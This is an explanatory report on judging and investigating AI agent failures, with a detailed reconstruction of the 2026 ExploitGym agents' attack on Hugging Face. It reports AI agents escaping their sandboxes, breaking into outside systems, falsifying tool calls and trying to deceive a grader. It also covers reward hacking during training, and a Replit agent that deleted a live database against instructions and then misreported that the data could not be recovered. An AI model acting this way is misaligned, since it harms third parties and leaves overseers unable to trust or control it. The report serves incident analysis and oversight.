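In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently decided whether each of the 150 recorded failures was genuine and, if so, which kind of mistake the agent had made. They agreed on 92.7 per cent of the 150 verdicts and disagreed on the other 11. In another 63 runs they agreed on the verdict but chose different categories, so they differed in 74 runs in total.

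Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs, along with 30 on which the models had agreed. Neither group knew the other's labels or the models'. If the groups agreed, their label was final. A majority vote settled the rest, presumably including the models' labels, since two groups that disagree cannot form a majority. For the remaining 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label the models had agreed on. This saved work, but any mistake both models made in those runs would have gone unnoticed.

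These runs were not easy for people to judge. The two groups of people agreed on 85.6 per cent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. One group thought the benchmark's verdict was wrong in 20.2 per cent of the 104 runs, and the other in 13.5 per cent. The figures for the models were 13.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet. The reviewed set contained every run on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher.

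### Naming the step that caused a failure

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than noticing it. A run can contain many mistakes, and to decide which ones mattered, the reader has to estimate what would have happened without each one. In one run from the audit, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. That could be a planning failure, if the agent had no other idea, or a failure of attention, if it did not notice that clicking had no effect. The models' kappa was 0.71 for verdicts but 0.41 for these categories of failure.

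*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents an early test, the Who&When benchmark. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

Mohammadi's 2026 experiment produced a much better figure, but on an easier task, since each run followed a script of only six steps and contained a single fault. The Qwen judge that checked every step named the right step for 84.4 per cent of the faults it detected, or 72.3 per cent of all the faults. The score also depended on how Mohammadi defined the right step. If the agent stopped too early, Mohammadi counted its last completed step as the fault, so a judge that named the missing next step was wrong.

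These results do not establish how accurately current judges find the cause of a failure in long, live runs. A judge's explanation of such a failure is best treated as a suggestion about where to look. Wiedmann and colleagues' prompt allows the judge to report that it cannot identify an error, so it does not have to invent a cause.

### Reviewers who know how the run ended

People judge a decision differently once they know its result, an effect called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known at the time. The students rated the same decision as better thought out when the result was good than when it was bad. Those who were asked said the result should not count, but it still affected their ratings.

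Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable once it is known. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known historical conflict and told some readers how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than the other readers did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgement. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

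A reviewer may judge the same action by an agent differently depending on its outcome. A reviewer who knows that the customer received her 80 euros may regard the confirmation the agent skipped as a formality, but if the money went to the wrong person, the same reviewer may call the omission reckless and insist that the danger was obvious.

The anaesthetists' reviews also support blind review. The versions differed only in how severe the harm was, so reviewers who did not know the severity could not have treated them differently. A shop can have one reviewer judge the agent's steps from a trace that ends at the refund request, and have someone else check whether the money arrived. Blind review cannot establish whether the result was right, because the reviewer has to see the result to judge that.

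Another remedy is to write the criteria before reading the run. The best evidence for this comes from hiring, where Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), found that people adjusted the requirements to suit whichever applicant had the gender they expected for the job. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicants' gender. Similarly, after hearing about a lost payment, a reviewer could decide that confirmation had been essential. But the coffee brand's rubric shows that criteria written in advance can omit the most important faults, so reviewers also need a place to report other problems, separately from the verdict.

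A second reviewer can try to refute what the first one found. Zhang and colleagues did this with 147 suspected problems in one batch of conversations, confirming 85 and rejecting 22 as mistakes by the reviewer or the judge. The company might otherwise have tried to fix problems that did not exist.

### When a judge is good enough

Whether a judge is accurate enough depends on how its verdicts will be used. If a person reads every run that the judge flags, a false alarm only wastes time, but a false pass may leave a customer without her money if the shop closes every case that the judge passes. The shop should decide how many errors of each kind it can accept before it tests the judge.

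The test needs runs like the shop's own, labelled by people who have not seen the judge's verdicts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the judge passes fewer than 5 per cent of failed runs, the shop needs at least 59 failed runs, and the judge must reject all of them. Some of the test runs should be pairs like Mohammadi's, so that a judge cannot do well by flagging everything.

Researchers should test a judge on runs they did not use to build it. *ScopeBench* had its first set of human labels available while developing its judge, so it had an expert label 100 further runs without knowing the judge's verdicts. The expert found no violations that the judge had missed, but confirmed violations in only 36 of the 50 runs the judge had flagged.

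The results also apply only to the setup that the shop tested, because a software update can change a judge's verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In Mohammadi's first test, the reply-only judge flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of hidden faults, depending on the type of fault. With the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software, it flagged between 20 and 26 per cent.

A judge that passes such a test can still raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of runs were faulty, only about 55 per cent of the flagged runs would contain a fault.

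For a single run, the shop doesn't have to rely on the judge's error rate if the judge must cite its evidence. In *ScopeBench*, a majority of the five people found a violation in 74 runs. In 70 of those runs, at least three people had independently marked one of the actions the judge cited. If a judge reports that the refund agent opened another customer's record, it can cite the tool call, and an employee can check it within a minute. But to check a report that the agent skipped the confirmation, the employee has to read every message the agent sent before the refund.

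## How investigators have reconstructed real runs

An employee can quickly check a judge's verdict if it cites one tool call, but the citation seldom explains why the agent acted as it did or what happened in parts of the run the trace doesn't cover. To find that out, someone has to piece together what the agent was told, what it received from other systems and what it did in response. Investigators have done this after several serious incidents, and the same procedure works for a case as small as an 80-euro refund.

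### The procedure

Each step relies on the ones before it, so the order matters.

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone repairs or restarts anything, the shop copies the trace, its database and its logs, and asks the payment provider to keep its own.
2. Fix the instruction and permissions as they stood. The shop needs the agent's standing instructions, the confirmation rule and the agent's access rights on the day of the refund, because an administrator may have changed them since.
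3. Build one timeline from independent clocks. The shop, the payment provider and the chat service each record their own times. A request that appears in two logs shows roughly how far apart their clocks are.
4. Mark each step as observed or inferred. The trace contains the call that opened the other customer's record, so that step is observed. If the provider's numbering suggests that it made three payments during the gap, those payments are inferred.
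5. Compare the agent's own account with outside records. The agent reported a refund, and the provider or the bank can confirm or contradict it.
6. Test rival explanations. The agent may have skipped the confirmation because its prompt lacked the rule, or it may have had the rule and ignored it. A copy of the prompt shows which.
7. State what remains unknown, and name the record that would settle it.

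In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face. The investigation shows why preserving evidence comes first. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff preserved files from an outside storage account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after detecting a break-in on its systems, so the two companies realised they might be investigating the same event.

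OpenAI was slower to copy the message board the agents had used to communicate, doing so on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents had by then gained enough control of the system to alter the board, and the investigators could not rule out changes made on 19 July.

### Building a timeline without timestamps

Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts that gave the approximate start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. They therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a fresh reply from a web server, and spread the entries in between evenly. If the agent saw the time t_a at entry a and t_b at entry b, the estimate for an entry i between them is

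t_i = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (i − a) / (b − a)

An agent that saw 14:00 at entry 40 and 14:10 at entry 60 would have reached entry 45 at about 14:02:30. This estimate assumes that every entry took the same amount of time, so one slow command can make it inaccurate.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating is easy. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were within a few minutes of them.

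An investigator who treats an estimated time as fact may report events in an impossible order. One of the analyses placed an agent's tampering with its transcript before the agents had set up their main message board. Wijk and colleagues now think that either the transcript was out of order, the estimate was far off, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

### Explanations and the information each one needs

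Once the events are in order, the investigator needs a list of possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides one, sorted into three groups. The list is based on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake.

System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same between runs. They include the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a run, such as an unclear task, a broken tool, or missing or false information. Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for visible behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

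The table applies the three groups to the confirmation that the refund agent skipped.

| Group | Possible explanation | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | An update removed the rule from the standing instructions | The instructions in force, the scaffold's logs, the list of changes to the system |
| Contextual factor | The tool for sending questions to customers was not working | The customer's request, the tool's error messages, its state before and after |
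| Cognitive error | The agent took the request itself as confirmation | The model's reasoning, messages and actions |

More than one explanation may be true. An update could have made the rule vague, and the agent could then have misread it. The shop cannot fix the misreading directly, so it would do better to fix the rule.

In the framework, the model's reasoning and actions help with all three groups, while documents about the system help only with system factors, and most information about tools helps only with contextual factors. Outsiders rarely see the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues discuss a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed outsiders to obtain confidential data. Public information was enough to establish that Copilot had followed an outsider's instructions, but not whether it had mistaken them for the user's or had recognised them as an outsider's and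 complied anyway. The full logs might settle this, although the written reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

Investigators can use the framework to generate hypotheses, but Ezell and colleagues did not test whether those who use it find the right cause more often. They also acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that some causes fit more than one group.

### Replaying a run

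An investigator can find out what the recorded tool calls do by executing them again on a copy of the original data, without involving the model. If the refund agent's recorded call creates one refund of 80 euros in a copy of the shop's database, that call is enough to explain the entry in the real one. Sun and colleagues rebuilt the final states of benchmark runs this way. In the refund case, however, the investigator has to simulate the payment provider to avoid paying the customer again, so the replay can't show what the real provider did during the two missing minutes.

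Giving the model the same prompt again produces a new run, which may go differently because of random variation, an update to the model, or changes in the web pages or records it reads. According to Ezell and colleagues, a faithful rerun requires the exact versions of the model and the system, the complete inputs, settings such as the temperature and random seed, and the same software environment.

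Investigators may be unable to rerun the model under the original conditions. OpenAI deactivated and locked away the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Even with the model, they would have had to recreate the messages that hundreds of other agents were posting at the time.

Even faithful reruns that go well are only weak evidence about the original, since a rare lapse may not recur in 20 attempts. To find out whether a step caused a failure, an investigator can restore the run to the point just before that step and continue it many times, both with the original step and with a changed one. Suppose the shop suspects that the agent skipped the confirmation because the customer wrote that she was in a hurry. The agent skips it in 18 of 20 continuations with her message and in 3 of 20 with a neutral one.

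If p₁ is the rate of failure with the original step and p₀ the rate with the changed one, the probability that the original failure depended on that step is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is 90 per cent and p₀ is 15 per cent. Of every 90 lapses that occur with the hurried message, at most 15 would have occurred anyway, so at least 75 (83 per cent) depended on the message. Both rates and this minimum are uncertain because there were only 20 continuations of each kind.

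Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said, in a passage Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. If a fault occurs only when two changes are combined, undoing either one removes it, so an investigator who tests just one may blame it alone. The investigator may also wrongly clear a change when either one could cause the fault by itself, because undoing just one then has no effect.

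After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made a similar comparison of rates, using a test it built to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Because OpenAI changed both together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also cannot establish that any particular agent in the attack would have behaved differently.

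OpenAI also gave recorded runs from the incident to the model that reviews risky tool calls in its programming product, and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The recordings are good evidence for that claim because the actions in them are fixed, but they are a poor guide to what would have happened next, since a blocked agent might have tried something else.

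### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the data in his live database. When he asked, the agent admitted this and told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway and recovered the data.

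The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion and wrong about the recovery. People tend to believe an admission because it counts against whoever makes it, but this one came with a false claim, so each claim needed its own check. The contents of the database confirmed the deletion, but only an attempt to restore the data could test the claim about recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent about the recovery, he might have rebuilt by hand what a backup already contained.

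The agent also wrote that it had panicked. No outside record could confirm this, and it is much less useful as an explanation than knowing why the agent had permission to delete live data.

### Faults in runs that nobody had questioned

Lemkin knew that something had gone wrong, but in other cases the first sign comes from a review of old records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a review of its past evaluations had found previously unnoticed breaches. A run that raised no alarm may therefore have had a fault that nobody checked for, and a later review can correct the verdict only if the records still exist.

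OpenAI conducted a similar review after the attack on Hugging Face, searching the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one run, an agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, but it got access to the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site display a specific update time, although the site offered no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time. The training system had rewarded both runs as successes, which made the model more likely to behave this way again.

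OpenAI acknowledges that such reviews benefit from hindsight. Its reviewers became better at finding this kind of conduct once they knew what it looked like. They may still be missing kinds that have not yet caused an incident.

### Three accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed a break-in at the company to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had analysed the attack largely with its own AI and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attacker as an "AI agent framework". Hugging Face could identify the kind of attacker from its logs, but the agents' instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

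OpenAI did not at first connect the attack with its own agents, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the preserved credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also turned up an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In its full report, published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' messages to one another back to May and admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

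OpenAI also invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate, and they published their findings on the same day.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | More than 17,000 events | Records of its own systems, training and evaluations | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Access | Its own systems | Its own systems and staff | Data supplied by OpenAI, and talks with nine researchers |
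| Time | First account within days, technical timeline in late July | About five weeks after finding the connection | Six days on site, in three visits |
| AI used to read the records | Its own AI tools | Described only as its latest research techniques | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Limits it stated | Effect on customers' data still unclear in the first account | Review of its response to such incidents still under way | Gaps in transcripts, unreliable AI readers, restricted dates and questions |

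The count of 17,000 events comes from the security company Elastic, which adds that Hugging Face's later timeline clarified that the agents had used two separate ways in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's timeline includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report is almost entirely text. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions but don't give their exact wording. The instructions allowed only one specified method, a rule the agents broke, and warned that any other would fail.

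### How the independent account changed

Wijk and colleagues rewrote their report substantially after each return visit, mostly because they received more data. They began their first visit, which took place on 30 and 31 July, with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI then gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

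On their second visit (5 and 6 August), they tested how complete the transcripts were by trying to trace random messages to the agents that had written them. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter. Most of the activity was therefore missing from the transcripts, even though OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in.

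For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI found them with a simple search for any agent that used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent. One remained unexplained.

From the new material, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a stage in some joint project. They also discovered the falsified tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

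The investigators could not have read all this themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

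GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Their findings are more dependable when someone can check them by looking up a message or an action. Their descriptions of what the agents were trying to achieve rely more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

The investigators took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI beforehand, but OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential information. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

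### Where the accounts differ

The two August reports agree closely on when the main events happened. OpenAI puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at about 09:40. An agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, at 16:07 according to OpenAI and at about 16:00 according to Wijk and colleagues. The agreement is reassuring, but the timelines are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies.

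Other details do not match. OpenAI counts 14 credentials in the discovery of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. The agent that founded the board made some test entries about seven hours before it wrote anything meant for others to read. OpenAI seems to have counted one of these entries as the first message, so both times can be right.

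The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither report makes clear whether they do.

A larger disagreement concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could deceive it. The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves within hours of finding one another on the message board, and the attack began more than two days later, so they had little reason to steal the answers. But about 700 agents took part, and some may have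 had other aims. OpenAI reports that agents also downloaded private test material, which is consistent with either motive.

The agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by a forbidden method, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, this is an error of understanding, and the investigators could see it only because they had the agents' reasoning.

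Contextual factors mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Difficulty may be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason joined the board more often, and an unsolved task keeps an agent working for longer. For the system factors, readers have only OpenAI's account of how training had rewarded similar conduct, because the independent investigation did not cover training.

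### What hundreds of runs can establish about one

Many runs carried out the attack, so most of the findings describe a group. For example, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Any one of them is therefore likely to have joined, but an investigator needs a particular agent's transcript or messages to establish that it did.

A transcript can be hard to interpret on its own. When the agents' computing environment was reset, part of a run was sometimes erased from both the transcript and the agent's own memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. Neither its transcript nor its own account could have established that it wrote them, but the messages had its name in them.

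Comparing a run with others can also help explain why it stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the runs ended them, because so many stopped together and the researchers had not seen the agents discuss running out of budget at that point. Someone who read only one of those transcripts might conclude instead that the agent had given up or used up its budget. The researchers did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm their explanation, and they do not know whether the agents would have achieved their goals.

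The shop can likewise compare its refund record with the payment provider's records for other shops. If those have the same two-minute gap, the refund agent probably did not cause it.

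## Who may authorise the agent to continue

Once the shop has found out all it can about the refund run, somebody still has to decide whether the agent may serve the next customer. Finding out what happened, judging it and accepting the risk of letting the agent continue are separate acts, though people often treat the third as part of the second. Each may need a different person.

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported that something was scanning the company's research network. OpenAI says that its staff traced the scan to agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were passing messages through a shared software store and using it to move around the network. The staff therefore had the main facts, and agents in a sealed test were not supposed to do this. The on-call team nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

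### Why a good verdict does not settle the decision

In an earlier example, a run that passed its check still had a 2.3 per cent chance of being a hidden failure. If such a failure would cost 10,000 euros, the expected loss is 0.023 × 10,000, or 230 euros. It is therefore worth paying an employee 100 euros to check the run by hand, even though it has passed, if the employee can prevent the loss when something is wrong.

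People also miss things. If q is the chance of a hidden failure, L the loss, d the share of failures that the employee would catch in time, and c the cost of the check, then checking pays when

q × d × L > c

A 100-euro check isn't worth the money if the employee catches fewer than about 43 per cent of the failures. The size of the loss matters just as much. On an 80-euro refund, the expected loss is only 1.84 euros, so a 100-euro check would cost far more than it could save. The sensible decisions for the two runs are therefore opposite, even though both runs have the same verdict and the same chance of being wrong.

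Permission to continue also differs from a verdict because it covers many runs rather than one. In the example, the automatic check passes 875 of every 1,000 runs, including 20 that failed. Those failures cost 10,000 euros each, or 200,000 euros in total, while checking all 875 runs by hand costs 87,500 euros. A manager who lets the agent continue without manual checks accepts the larger cost, even if the run under review succeeded.

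This calculation is a starting point, and it can fail in several ways. If the shop knows only that the chance of a hidden failure is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the expected loss is anywhere from 50 to 500 euros, and the shop can no longer use the rule to decide whether to pay for the check. The expected loss also does not show whether the shop could survive the worst case. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 2.3 million euros also has an expected loss of 230 euros, but losing 2.3 million would bankrupt a small shop.

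The rule also does not account for who bears the risk. OpenAI's on-call team was in effect accepting a risk for Hugging Face, which had no say.

### Five candidates

The person supervising the run can act soonest and knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. OpenAI has since strengthened this role. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop. But a supervisor may have only some of the relevant information. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how significant the agents' message board was, although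 colleagues had already noticed it.

The organisation that deploys the agent has the best claim to authorise it to continue when the harm would fall on its own customers. It wrote the rules, knows what harm a mistake would do, and can change what the agent has access to. It must also know which of its people gave the agent its authority. SC Media, a computer security publication, advises tracing an agent's login back through each delegation to the human who first authorised it, and suggests that an organisation should be able to do this within two minutes for any login in use. It admits that few organisations keep a full register of what each agent may do, and recommends starting with a manual inventory of the agents in high-consequence work, their tools and their owners.

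The developer can examine the training and withdraw a faulty model from every customer at once, which no single deployer can do. However, developers lose money and time when they stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Developers can also miss faults in their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity tests later revealed.

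An outside body has no product to sell, and it can represent people who bear the risk without agreeing to it. But it may stop useful work, because it gets the blame for accidents and little credit for benefits. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warn that US government action against Anthropic could weaken the country's defences by discouraging companies from building tools that find and repair software flaws.

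An automatic gate can examine every action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Gates and the people who overrule them both make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Responsibility for a loss rests with whoever set the gate's threshold, because they accepted the risk in advance.

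Different people should decide when to stop the agent and when to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes some time, so the supervisor and the gate should both be able to stop the agent. A mistaken restart can harm strangers, so the person who approves it should have the full findings and be accountable for the result.

### The authorising official in NIST's framework

The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which the US standards institute NIST wrote for federal computer systems, separates the assessor, who tests whether a system's safeguards work, from the authorising official, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official reads the assessor's report, the security plan and a list of known weaknesses with repair dates, then refuses permission or grants it, with conditions and an end date if needed.

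The role must go to a senior government employee, so an agency cannot give it to the contractor that built the system. A deputy may prepare the decision but may not make it. The document names the person who made the decision, so if something goes wrong, nobody can claim that the system kept running without anyone deciding that it should.

An official can realistically authorise a class of runs, such as refunds up to a certain amount, but not each run of an agent that works in minutes. The official can require a new decision when the model, its tools or its permissions change. A signature doesn't guarantee that the official understood the risk, and a busy executive may approve whatever arrives.

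NIST's newer *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and looser. It recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and that organisations settle who can switch a system off, but it does not create an authorising official. OpenAI's plans after the July attack are closer to the older framework, since the company intends to specify "decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause an activity and who may approve restoring it.

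### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides these duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The most relevant articles apply to high-risk systems.

- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority.
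- Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

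Until the provider has informed the authority, Article 73 also prohibits it from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to suspend the system but does not specify who in the organisation may end the suspension.

The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 begin on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. None of these four articles is likely to apply to a shop's refund agent.

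Large general-purpose models have separate rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 already requires developers of the riskiest of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But it argues that this duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model behind most of the July attack. If that is right, the law may not cover a dangerous model while only its developer can decide whether to continue.

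### Authority is not liability

Permission to run an agent doesn't determine who pays for the harm it does. If the 80 euros never arrived, the shop still owes the customer the money, whichever manager approved the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

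Liability can improve decisions by making the organisation that takes a risk pay for it. It can replace outside permission only if victims know enough to sue, because the argument some economists would make for it assumes that a company will be careful if it expects to pay for every accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and that the two the company had managed to reach had not noticed.

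Legal action also tends to come after the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, more than a month after the attack. Such an inquiry may establish who was at fault, but it doesn't stop a run already under way.

### The pauses and restarts of 2026

Both companies stopped and restarted important work during the summer and autumn. Much of it was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

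| Decision | Who decided | Stated condition | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets a test continue, 27 June | On-call staff advised it | None | OpenAI's own responders |
| OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests, 7 July | OpenAI, naming nobody | None, but it had made repairs to the shared software store | OpenAI mentions no separate check |
| OpenAI restarts its largest training run, 28 August | OpenAI, naming nobody | New safety and security requirements in place | An internal safety group and a board committee reviewed the repairs in general |
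| OpenAI resumes training its most capable models, 1 October | OpenAI | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI's own teams of agents |
| Anthropic resumes cybersecurity tests, by 31 August | Anthropic | New monitoring and isolation, and a list of practices for outside testers | Anthropic, with a review by METR planned |
| Anthropic resumes most of its higher-risk training, by 31 August | Anthropic | New monitoring inside the training environments | Anthropic, with manual reviews for some environments still to come |

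The restart on 7 July shows how a decision can rest on an incomplete finding. Agents had gained administrator control of the software store, so OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route they had used and removed a shared password. A day after the tests resumed, agents found another way to leave messages in the store and reached the public internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. Whoever approved the restart had evidence about one flaw in the software but may not have known that agents were cooperating.

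In August, OpenAI set a condition for further training that was hard for anyone else to test. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run would wait for "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then explained the restart mainly by the new requirements for the training environment. It also included some evidence about alignment from simulated tests modelled on the July attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and the new model Astra never did. But OpenAI had not published what result would be sufficient, so outsiders could not tell whether the run had met the condition. Axios reports that the White House learned of the plan to delay Astra's release because OpenAI chose to inform it.

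OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This was about three weeks after the August restart, which may not have caused it. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the models now train on stored copies of web pages.

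These tests are better evidence than a list of new rules, because the agents had a real chance to break the defences. But OpenAI's conclusion is fairly narrow. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may exist. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the training had resumed, and this was the latest reported status in late October.

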